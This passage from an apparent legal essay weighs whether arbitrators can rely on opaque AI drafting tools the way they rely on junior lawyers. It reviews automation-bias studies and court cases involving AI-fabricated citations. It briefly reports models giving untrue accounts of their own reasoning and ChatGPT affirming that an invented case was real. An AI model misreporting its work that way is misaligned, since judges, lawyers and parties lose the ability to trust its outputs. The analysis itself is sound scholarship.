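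The Yukos ruling strongly supports the analogy. If a junior may write most of the key chapters in a $50 billion case, it is hard to object to an AI draft merely because of who or what wrote it. Puertas and Álvarez read the decision as widening what secretaries may do, since an earlier proposal for a uniform standard would have barred them from drafting the substantive parts of an award.

Both courts, however, largely took the arbitrators' review on trust. Popplewell had the time records and the arbitrators' own account. The Dutch court had less, and it put the burden on Russia to show what had happened inside a confidential process. Puertas and Álvarez acknowledge that some people will think this demands evidence a challenger can hardly obtain. Vlas (2021), advising the Dutch Supreme Court as its advocate general, wrote that Dutch law also requires a breach of the arbitrators' mandate to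 be serious enough to justify annulment, and that the decisive question is whether the arbitrators would have decided differently without the breach.

AI makes such a challenge harder in one way, because an arbitrator can use a chatbot without anyone knowing, while a secretary is a named person who bills for the work. *Fabrication and Delegation* (Bell, 2025) discusses an American case in which a man named LaPaglia, who had lost a claim against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court to set aside the award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the job to AI. He pointed out that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club and had wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and that the 29-page award came out 15 days after the last brief. A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked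 machine-written, and got the answer that it probably was. The court had not ruled when Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, described the case in October 2025.

Most of that evidence is about authorship, so a court that followed the Dutch reasoning would give it little weight even if it were much stronger. But LaPaglia also alleged that the award contained facts that were not in the record and that neither side had argued. If that is true, it is relevant to the question that matters, which is whether the arbitrator checked the draft for correctness, because an arbitrator who did should have removed those facts.

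### Can the arbitrator question it?

An arbitrator who doubts a junior's memo can ask the junior about it. Suppose the memo on the late claim gives May 2024 as the filing date. When asked why, the junior might admit taking the date from the fuller pleading without opening the notice of arbitration. People often misdescribe their reasons, but they usually know whether they opened a document, and after this admission the arbitrator knows to check the notice.

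A model's answer to the same question may not describe what produced the date. Researchers have begun to measure how often models report their reasoning accurately. Bell cites a study in which explanations from GPT-3, an early model, got worse by much more than human explanations did as the questions got harder. Ilhão Moreira and Zhang report that models often insisted on false statements of law when users challenged them. Both findings concern old models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

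The arbitrator may not need the model's answer to the question in the example. Many tools can log which files the software opened and which passages it retrieved. If the log shows that the software never opened the notice, the arbitrator learns the same thing as from the junior's admission, without relying on anyone's honesty. But the log won't show why the model gave one letter more weight than another. A junior could at least try to explain that, though people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable.

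### Does it have a record?

The chairman in *P v Q* had worked in the same building as the secretary for a year, "cheek by jowl". Someone in that position learns that a junior is, say, excellent on contract law but careless with dates, and checks the work accordingly. An arbitrator who has used an AI tool for a year may also learn its strengths and weaknesses, but the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, and that experience may then be a poor guide to what needs checking.

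A developer can, however, test a model more thoroughly than any arbitrator could test a junior. The developer can give the model a thousand limitation problems with known answers, then run them all again with one fact changed. A junior would notice being given the same file twice, but a model can be tested this way repeatedly. If changing only the claimant's nationality changes the answer from "in time" to "too late", the developer has found a serious bias.

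Bell thinks machine bias is worse than human bias because it is harder to detect and correct. Parties can watch how a human arbitrator asks questions and which side gets more attention, and people can learn to recognise their own prejudices. Stefer and Fricke think AI bias is easier to trace, because someone can analyse the data behind it. That seems optimistic for a language model trained on far more text than anyone could read. But Bell's argument is mainly about an AI that replaces the arbitrator. A secretary works mostly out of the parties' sight, so they have little chance to observe a secretary's bias either. In support work, bias is probably easier to detect in an AI than in a secretary because an AI can be tested repeatedly, provided someone runs the tests and publishes the results. Such testing is difficult in arbitration, because most awards are confidential and testers have few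 real cases to use.

### Does it show doubt?

Juniors often show when they are unsure. They write "I could not find any authority on this point", hesitate when the arbitrator asks, or hand in a section that is noticeably thinner than the rest. Some juniors bluff, so these signs are imperfect, but they help a busy reader see where to check. A model can write a wrong paragraph as smoothly as a right one. It is worth asking the model to mark uncertain points, but the marks help only if they tend to fall on the actual errors.

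Bell observes that judges and arbitrators respond well to documents that look articulate and authoritative. Even when there are warning signs, they may not act on them. In a 2024 case Bell describes, someone tried to enforce a forged £70 million arbitration award in England. The judge who first saw the papers found them hard to follow, but put this down to the writers' English and let the application through. It is unclear whether AI was used in the forgery.

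### Does it make familiar mistakes?

Most arbitrators were once juniors, so they know the mistakes juniors make, such as missing a recent case, misreading a date, or arguing too hard for the side they find sympathetic. Some AI errors look just like these, but others don't. Stefer and Fricke give the example of a system that learned to make predictions from a file's size instead of its contents, which a supervisor would not think to ask a junior about.

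A junior's mistake also affects only the few cases the junior works on, while a tool can repeat its mistake for everyone who uses it. According to Bell, the Frankfurt District Court uses an IBM tool to help draft judgments in about 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger claims a year, and a judge edits and issues each one. A single flaw in the tool could affect thousands of passengers. But that flaw would also be easier to find than one spread across hundreds of juniors, and one repair would fix it for every later case.

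Shared errors also weaken the protection adversarial procedure gives. The claimant is supposed to find the letter that the arbitrator's tool missed. Suppose the claimant's lawyers and the arbitrator each have a 10% chance of overlooking it. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it only 1% of the time. If they search with the same model and it tends to miss that kind of letter, the chance that both overlook it could be close to 10%. Two junior lawyers may also tend to miss the same things, particularly if they trained at the same firm, but they are unlikely to be as similar as two copies of the same software.

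### Can anyone discipline it?

A junior who invents a case may lose a job and perhaps a career, and so has a reason to be careful before the arbitrator has checked anything. A model faces no such penalty. Its developer has a commercial reason to reduce errors, but Bell points out that liability is hard to assign when different companies may have collected the data, built the model and deployed it.

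This difference is smaller than it first appears, because the parties have never looked mainly to the secretary for a remedy. The arbitrators sign the award and are responsible for it, whoever drafted it, and that does not change when AI replaces the junior. The process does lose one careful person below the arbitrators, and how much that matters depends on whether the arbitrators' own responsibility leads them to check more.

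### What AI does better

AI's speed is an advantage, but it makes the arbitrator's time for checking the bottleneck. A junior lawyer who needs a week to write a memo limits how much the arbitrator can delegate. A tool that produces forty pages in a few minutes removes that limit.

Speed and breadth are more valuable when they help the arbitrator test a view. Aidan Xu, a Singapore judge whom Bell quotes, describes experiments in which AI drafts judgments for different outcomes so that the judge can look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Few tribunals would pay a junior lawyer to draft an award for each outcome. This use also fits Popplewell's advice better than a single draft does, since the tool makes the best case for each side without recommending either. Bell is much more hostile to the single draft and calls having humans check an AI's conclusion "particularly insidious". Stefer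 and Fricke likewise warn that a draft can anchor arbitrators even when they know it leaves out recent law.

### Which differences come from opacity?

One way to sort the differences is to imagine that researchers had solved the black-box problem. Anyone could read, in plain English, exactly what caused each output, but the model was otherwise the same. Some of the differences from a junior would disappear and others would not:

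| Difference from a junior | If anyone could read the model's workings | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Its account of its own work may be untrue | The arbitrator could read the cause directly | Opacity |
| Wrong answers sound as good as right ones | The prose would be just as smooth, but weak grounds would be visible to anyone who looked | Reliability, made worse by opacity |
| It makes unfamiliar errors | It would still make them, but testers could see more of them coming | Reliability, made worse by opacity |
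| One error recurs in many cases | It would recur until someone fixed it, but the cause would be easier to find | Reliability, made worse by opacity |
| An update can make its record out of date | Users would still need new tests | Reliability |
| Nobody can discipline it | Nothing would change | Accountability |
| The parties may not know that the tribunal used it | Nothing would change | Accountability |

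Only the first difference is purely a matter of opacity, and logs already make up for part of it. A readable model would help with the next three, but it would mostly help the people who test and repair the tool. An arbitrator with an award to finish would rarely have time to read the model's workings. The accountability problems need rules about disclosure and record-keeping, and the Yukos case shows that human assistants raise one of them too.

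The analogy therefore supports letting arbitrators use opaque AI, but not trusting its output as they would trust a good junior's. Trust in a junior comes from supervision, conversation and a shared understanding of how lawyers make mistakes. With a model, the arbitrator has to replace much of that with testing and closer checks of the work itself. In both *P v Q* and Yukos, whether the arrangement was lawful depended on the arbitrators actually reading the drafts and making up their own minds.

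## Do people catch the errors in AI advice?

A court can ask arbitrators whether they reviewed a draft, but it can rarely find out how well they reviewed it. Experiments can measure this, because the researcher knows which advice is wrong and can count how often people correct it. The results suggest that people both accept wrong advice they had the means to reject and reject correct advice that would have improved their answers. Lawyers mostly worry about people accepting wrong advice, but rejecting correct advice can reduce accuracy just as much.

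### How automation bias works

Suppose the memo on the late claim gives May 2024 as the filing date, but the notice of arbitration went out in February 2023. Automation bias makes people search less, put in less effort, and give the machine's answer more weight than it deserves, which could stop the arbitrator from correcting the date. They may never open the notice, because the memo already supplies a date. They may open it but skim it. Or they may see the February date and still go with the memo, assuming there was some reason for the software to use the later one.

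Failing to check AI advice and deferring to it despite seeing an error need different remedies. Putting the notice next to the memo helps an arbitrator who would not have looked for it, but does little for one who notices the discrepancy and defers to the memo anyway.

Researchers found this pattern long before language models, in aviation, healthcare, the military and industrial process control, where people used a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking at other information. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explained it as a problem of attention. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review linked it to workload and to differences in how individuals think. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, supports the link to workload. It found that people relied more on the software when they were short of time.

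### Does a better tool make people careless?

How much a reviewer checks should depend partly on how often they expect to find a mistake. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), built a simple model of this. A reviewer sees a recommendation and can either accept it or pay a cost, C, to check it. A correct decision is worth 1, and a check always produces one. So the reviewer gains from checking only if

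chance that the recommendation is wrong > C.

Decisions can become less accurate as a tool improves, then more accurate again as it improves further. Suppose C is 0.1. If the recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks it and always decides correctly. If a better tool cuts that chance to 8%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the reviewer accepts the recommendation and 8% of decisions are wrong. If the tool improves again and the chance falls to 1%, only 1% of decisions are wrong.

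The reviewer in this model is rational, because the effort they save benefits them more than the errors harm them. In an arbitration, however, the arbitrator saves the effort while the parties bear the errors. For simplicity, Dell'Acqua also assumes that people who check are never wrong.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at maths. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so there was a right answer for each. Recruiters worked with no tool or with one of three that differed in accuracy, and the instructions stated how accurate the tool was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the last 32 counted. After adjustment for differences between the recruiters, the results were:

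| Tool's accuracy | Followed the tool | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than with the 75% one. They averaged about 7.2 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively, on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. That difference is of borderline statistical significance. The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that claims the recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than with no tool, but the table does not support that claim.

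Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions for the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some", so nobody can tell whether the wording or the percentages produced the result.

Collins is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The time figures are strong, but they don't quite show people becoming less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while the weaker tool made people spend 50% longer. The number of CV sections they clicked on hardly differed.

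The table shows a bigger loss from distrust. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. They must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, even if they corrected none of its errors. Recruiters who had read that their tool was almost always right still overruled it 15% of the time. More experienced recruiters gained less from this near-perfect tool than less experienced ones (11 points against 17).

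Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. A tribunal can't do that, because the parties chose its members to decide, but it shouldn't assume that reviewing the AI's advice makes the result more accurate.

### Following advice against one's own judgment

Saving effort cannot explain every case of over-reliance. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, used a game in which players had the relevant information in front of them. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner, 2023) describes the design. A player can keep a sum of money or send all of it to a partner. Sending triples the money, and the partner then returns half or keeps everything, so a player who sends €10 gets back either €15 or nothing. Players change partners every round. In one round, the player receives advice based on the new partner's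 past behaviour, labelled as coming from an expert or an AI.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, often leaving themselves and others worse off. Players received advice only once, so they had no experience that could justify trusting it over their own view. The researchers compared players' choices with their stated hunches and with the choices of a control group that received no advice.

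The game is a poor model of checking a memo's facts, because players could not know for certain what a partner would do, while an arbitrator who doubts a filing date can check it in the notice. The game is closer to judging a recommended outcome in a hard case, where the arbitrator has read everything and still has to choose.

An experiment with teachers suggests that professionals can also correct an AI's errors less fully than a person's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark. They varied whether the mark was labelled as a human's or an AI's and, separately, whether it was too harsh or too lenient. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they thought an AI, rather than a human, had given the original.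 More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the study tested the standard reassurance that "a human will check its work".

This complicates the comparison with tribunal secretaries. If arbitrators behave like these teachers, they will correct an AI draft that is unfair to one party less than they would the same draft from a junior lawyer, even though they understand the junior's mistakes better.

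### Ignoring advice that is right

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured both failures in the same people. They point out that agreeing with a tool is weak evidence that someone relied on it, since the person may have reached the same answer alone. So they had participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then see the AI's advice and judge again. Of the 199 participants, recruited online, the relevant group here is the 100 who saw the advice without any explanation.

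When these participants disagreed with the advice, they switched answers about three times in ten, almost regardless of who was right. They kept their initial answer 72% of the time when it was right and the advice was wrong, and 70% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) attribute over-reliance and under-reliance generally to the same weakness, which is that people often can't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

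The participants' accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. The researchers had deliberately picked reviews so that the tool was right on only half of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. The experiment therefore can't show that people wasted a tool that was right 86% of the time, which is how Buijsman reads the result. The real evidence that people relied on the tool too little is that they kept 70% of their wrong answers when its advice was correct.

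That figure may not generalise well, for two reasons. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so participants had little to go on when they disagreed with the tool. Schemmer and colleagues also warn that answering first may have made people cling to their answers. Similarly, forming a view before looking at an AI draft probably protects judges from automation bias, but it may also make them slower to accept the draft when it is right.

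Another experiment, by Yin and colleagues in 2019, found that people respond only weakly to a tool's accuracy. Buijsman reports that participants who read that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who read that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had only slightly more effect. Participants agreed around 75% of the time with a model that was right 55% of the time, and only 85–90% of the time with one that was always right. So people rely too much on poor tools and too little on excellent ones.

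People can do better under the right conditions. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 crowd workers played a game in which they drilled for oil with a tool suggesting where to drill. They relied on the tool roughly in line with its accuracy, and showed neither automation bias nor excessive distrust. But each click immediately showed them how much oil was there, and each player had 75 clicks to learn from, whereas an arbitrator may never find out whether a particular memo was right.

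Making people more suspicious of AI advice is not enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people received AI help with tasks that included logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers tried displaying a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words with high model uncertainty, and giving answers that implied a conclusion without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

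### When does review improve on the tool?

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a human and a tool together covers both failures. Take a tool that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who accepts 95% of its right answers and catches and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. As before, every right answer the reviewer rejects becomes an error. The pair's accuracy is

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.885, or 88.5%.

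Out of 1,000 memos, the reviewer fixes 30 wrong ones and introduces errors into 45 right ones. The tool alone would have got 900 right, but the tool and reviewer together get 885.

This reviewer is not obviously careless. They wrongly reject only one right memo in twenty, and they catch nearly a third of the errors. They lose because there are nine right memos for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. If the false alarms stay the same and the catch rate changes, the result is:

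| Share of errors caught | Accuracy of the pair | Compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | −4.5 points |
| 30% | 88.5% | −1.5 points |
| 45% | 90.0% | No difference |
| 60% | 91.5% | +1.5 points |
| 90% | 94.5% | +4.5 points |

A catch rate of 45% is not easy to reach. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40% of the time when it came without explanations. A reviewer who caught 40% of the errors here would bring the pair to 89.5% accuracy, still slightly below the tool alone.

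Schemmer and colleagues give a general condition for human involvement to beat the tool, which is that the errors people fix must outnumber the right answers they spoil. With a for the tool's accuracy, k for the share of right answers that the reviewer keeps and c for the share of errors caught, this means

c > a × (1 − k) / (1 − a).

The required catch rate rises quickly as the tool improves. For a reviewer who wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty, it is:

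| Tool's accuracy | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

When the AI is right 98% of the time, only 20 memos in every thousand are wrong, but the reviewer spoils 49 correct ones by rejecting them. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the reviewer would have to reject far fewer correct memos.

It is harsh to assume that every wrongly rejected answer becomes an error, because an arbitrator who doubts a correct filing date will usually open the notice and find that the memo was right. If this rescues half of the wrongly rejected memos, the original reviewer turns 22.5 correct answers per thousand memos into errors instead of 45, and the pair scores 90.75%, a little better than the tool. Doubt lowers accuracy when the arbitrator overrules the memo on instinct instead of taking the time to check the file.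 Checking is easier in legal review than in guessing which hotel reviews are fake, since many of the facts can be looked up.

The calculation also gives every error equal weight. A reviewer who catches few errors, but reliably catches those that would decide a case, may be worth having even if the overall score falls.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

The catch rate, assumed fixed so far, may fall in practice as the tool improves. Suppose a proper check of a memo's dates takes ten minutes and finds every wrong date. If one memo in ten has a wrong date, the arbitrator finds one error per 100 minutes of checking. If one in fifty does, finding an error takes more than eight hours. Someone who has spent a working day confirming correct dates has an understandable reason to stop checking, which is what Dell'Acqua's model predicts.

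Rare errors also give people less chance to learn what the errors look like. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practiced with the tool on eight applications. On average, those with the 75% accurate tool would have seen two mistakes, and those with the 85% accurate tool just over one.

A good record builds trust as well. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the tool more were more likely to switch to its right answers, but also to give up their own right answers for its wrong ones.

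The errors that remain may be subtler too. A developer can eliminate invented cases fairly easily by checking every citation against a database. It is much harder to make sure the tool never overlooks a letter suspending the time limit, and an arbitrator is less likely to notice that mistake.

A more accurate tool is usually still the better choice. Suppose the tool in the example improves from 90% to 95% accuracy and the reviewer, who used to catch 30% of its errors, stops catching any. Their combined accuracy still rises, from 88.5% to 90.25%. It falls only if the reviewer was already good at catching errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 90% tool's errors brings the combined accuracy to 93.5%. If the same reviewer becomes less careful with the better tool and catches only 30% of its errors, combined accuracy drops to 91.75%. Dell'Acqua's results fit this pattern, since the advantage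 of the weaker tool came mostly from the experienced recruiters. The decisions of the most diligent arbitrators may therefore suffer most from a tool that is nearly always right.

### What happens when judges get algorithmic advice?

Most of the evidence on judges concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* (March 2026) and found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. If anything, judges often override the scores, which have had modest effects at most.

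The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In some of them, the court saw a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in pretrial release decisions. The court's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but the rate of mistakes about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the rate in cases without a score.

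This is weaker evidence about judges than it sounds. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part. That judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score in only half of their cases may ignore it. The same judge might rely on it much more if it came with every case. Raji and Liu also model judges who follow a tool less after they see it make mistakes, or after it labels more defendants "high risk" than they can respond to. The 70% also includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without the score.

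Overriding an algorithm's advice can make decisions better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues in which some of the judges did better than the algorithm. These judges made good use of information the algorithm didn't have, and were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. They also found that the advice had less influence over time, although automation bias might have been expected to grow.

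These findings don't transfer easily to research memos and draft rulings, which the review doesn't cover. Most risk scores come from simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, so we can learn little about opaque tools from the trial in Wisconsin. Judges also have a much stronger reason to accept a research memo than a score, because a judge who rejects the memo has to do the research, while disregarding a score takes no extra work.

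Judges are not resistant to advice in general, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. They also list several experiments in which judges were susceptible to anchoring, the pull of a figure or suggestion they have already seen. These experiments support the Los Angeles judge's worry about "reference points".

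### Would lawyers do better than the people in these experiments?

Many participants were members of the public doing short online tasks for small bonuses. An arbitrator knows far more about limitation periods than these participants knew about hotel reviews, so an arbitrator has a better chance of recognising bad advice. Arbitrators may also have information that the tool lacks, for instance from hearing the witnesses.

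Expertise probably makes people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice, rather than removing both failures. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but may lead them to underuse its correct advice. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters showed the same tendency when they had a near-perfect tool. The teachers suggest that experts are not always sceptical, however, and time pressure makes careful review harder for everyone. A senior arbitrator with a free afternoon may review AI advice much better than any participant in these studies, but may lose that advantage with three awards due that week.

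The experiments also involve long runs of similar tasks, which may themselves make people inattentive. A single large arbitration is nothing like that, but the work of the Frankfurt judges who use a drafting tool for thousands of air passenger claims is much closer to the experiments.

The public may not press for careful review. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. But the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human hardly scrutinised it.

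## Does being responsible make people verify?

A human with the final say has to answer for the decision, and lawyers tend to assume that this makes them careful. Someone who could be fined for a mistake, or have to explain it to a higher court, has a reason to check for mistakes before deciding. The case for tolerating opaque tools depends on this assumption.

Psychologists have tested this idea in aviation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. But in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. The pilots who double-checked the automation were the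 ones who already felt accountable. So responsibility can make people check, but telling them they are responsible may not be enough.

### The signature in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known legal failure, from 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to find cases that would help them resist the airline's motion to dismiss. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with fabricated quotations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about content invented by AI. Steven Schwartz had done the research, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. A lawyer who signs a US federal filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries, but LoDuca had not looked up the cases.

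The airline's lawyers did not need to understand ChatGPT to catch the fake cases. They searched for the cases, could not find them and told the judge. Schwartz's own check was to ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.

At first the lawyers could say they had not known that a chatbot might invent a case, but that does not excuse what they did when the court asked for copies of the decisions. They handed in texts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance", and gave weight to their decision to "double down" instead of correcting the record. Responsibility may have discouraged them from checking at this stage. Someone who has already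 signed a false statement has a motive not to look closely, because a proper check would prove the fault was theirs.

### What 2,300 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, built the database. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the latest figure, more than 2,293.

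Most entries in Charlotin's database are decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. A mistake is included only if somebody noticed it, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin heard of it, so the database cannot show how often people fail to check. The 2,300 cases would be about one in 435 if there were a million AI-assisted filings, or one in 43 if there were 100,000, and nobody knows which total is closer. Some of the growth in cases must also come from heavier use of AI. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

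Other figures are also hard to interpret because they lack denominators. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases in which a lawyer's filing contained suspected or proven AI errors. Solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the firms involved. Most American law firms are small, so this figure might be close to what chance would produce. It could also mean that small firms check less, perhaps because they have fewer staff and cheaper research subscriptions.

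Many of the people in these cases are not lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of the British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. In the US, figures from the company LawDistrict, published in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, put the share of self-represented people at 60%. People representing themselves may have no access to a legal database and may not know they need one, so their failures are weak evidence of how an experienced arbitrator would behave.

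The same LawDistrict analysis sorted 3,609 errors by type, which helps with the question of what a simple lookup would catch:

| Type of error | Share | The check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | 53% | Search for its name |
| A real case that the filing misdescribes | 26% | Read the relevant part of the case |
| A quotation that is not in the case | 20% | Open the case and search for the words |

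So a search for the name would catch about half of the recorded errors, and opening the cited case would catch nearly all the rest. Neither check involves the model. But the table probably exaggerates how often lookups are enough, because an invented case is the easiest error for an opponent to spot and for a judge to describe. A filing that cites only real cases, describes them correctly and leaves out the one that decides the point would rarely reach the database. Williams calls this kind of mistake an error of omission. Nothing in the output shows what is missing, so the only way to find it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

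### When the judge's own order is wrong

The argument relies most on judges, and some of them have issued orders with the same kinds of errors. In October 2025, Chuck Grassley, then chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned two federal judges about faulty rulings.

One was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who "may not even exist". Wingate told the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft. The draft had reached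 the public docket without the usual review in chambers, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight".

The first order might have been a filing accident, but the second is harder to excuse. The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days, and the court replaced the order with a backdated, corrected version, describing the mistakes as "clerical". The corrected version still cited an appeal decision that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. When it reissued the order, the court knew that the draft was unreliable and that people were reading it closely. If responsibility reliably made people verify, somebody in chambers would have looked up every case first.

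In October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the injunction that Wingate had since granted and ordered a different judge to take over, but it imposed no sanction. The panel also accused the district court of misreading the law, and Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's aside that the culprit might be, "being charitable, its AI agent". Opacity matters here, though in an unusual way, because outsiders could not tell whether a slanted reading of precedent came from the judge, the clerk or the software. The panel thought that an observer might doubt the court's impartiality. A record of what the clerk asked, what Perplexity answered and what the judge changed would settle most of that doubt, and an account of the model's internal workings would add little.

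The other federal judge was Julien Neals in New Jersey, who withdrew a ruling in a securities case in July 2025 after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated outcomes. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, against chambers policy, and that the ruling had gone out before the normal review. Most of the cited cases were real, so someone would have had to open them to find the errors, as searching for their names would not have been enough.

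Judges elsewhere have made the simpler mistake of citing cases that do not exist. Dechert describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator about using ChatGPT for research, and whose order cited two such cases. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a junior civil judge cited four in a property dispute in 2025. The state's High Court let the order stand because the judge had applied the correct legal principles. But India's Supreme Court, which took up the matter in early 2026, considered that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, and more serious than an ordinary legal error.

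The High Court's approach is close to Slosser and Olsen's view that only the quality of the justifying reasons counts. On this view, the fake cases did not matter if the principles were right. But a judge who had not noticed that all four authorities were fictional can hardly have checked the principles against them, and the parties had no assurance that anyone else had. The Supreme Court was concerned with the judge's conduct, so both courts could be right, since the order might be legally sound and the judge might still have failed the parties.

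### The award in *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The American challenge to an arbitrator's suspected use of ChatGPT ended when a federal court held that it lacked jurisdiction, according to Webber Wentzel's *AI walks into an arbitration*. The court therefore never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI to write the award or had relied on facts that neither side had put forward.

Arbitrators have less to fear from a mistake than lawyers do. Courts in most countries do not review an award for ordinary errors of fact, and arbitrators are generally immune from claims for damages unless they act in bad faith. Their reputation matters a great deal, since parties choose whom to appoint. But most awards are confidential, so a careless one may harm the arbitrator's reputation only with the two sides, and perhaps only with the side that lost.

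For each of these decisions, it is possible to name a check that needed no knowledge of the model:

| Decision or filing | What was wrong | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Mata* | Invented cases | A search for their names |
| Mississippi order | Invented parties, declarations, statutory phrases and a case | The court file, the statute and a case search |
| New Jersey ruling | False quotations, misstated outcomes | Opening the cited cases |
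| Oklahoma order | Two invented cases | A search for their names |
| Andhra Pradesh order | Four invented cases | A search for their names |
| *LaPaglia* award (alleged) | Facts that neither side had argued | The hearing record |

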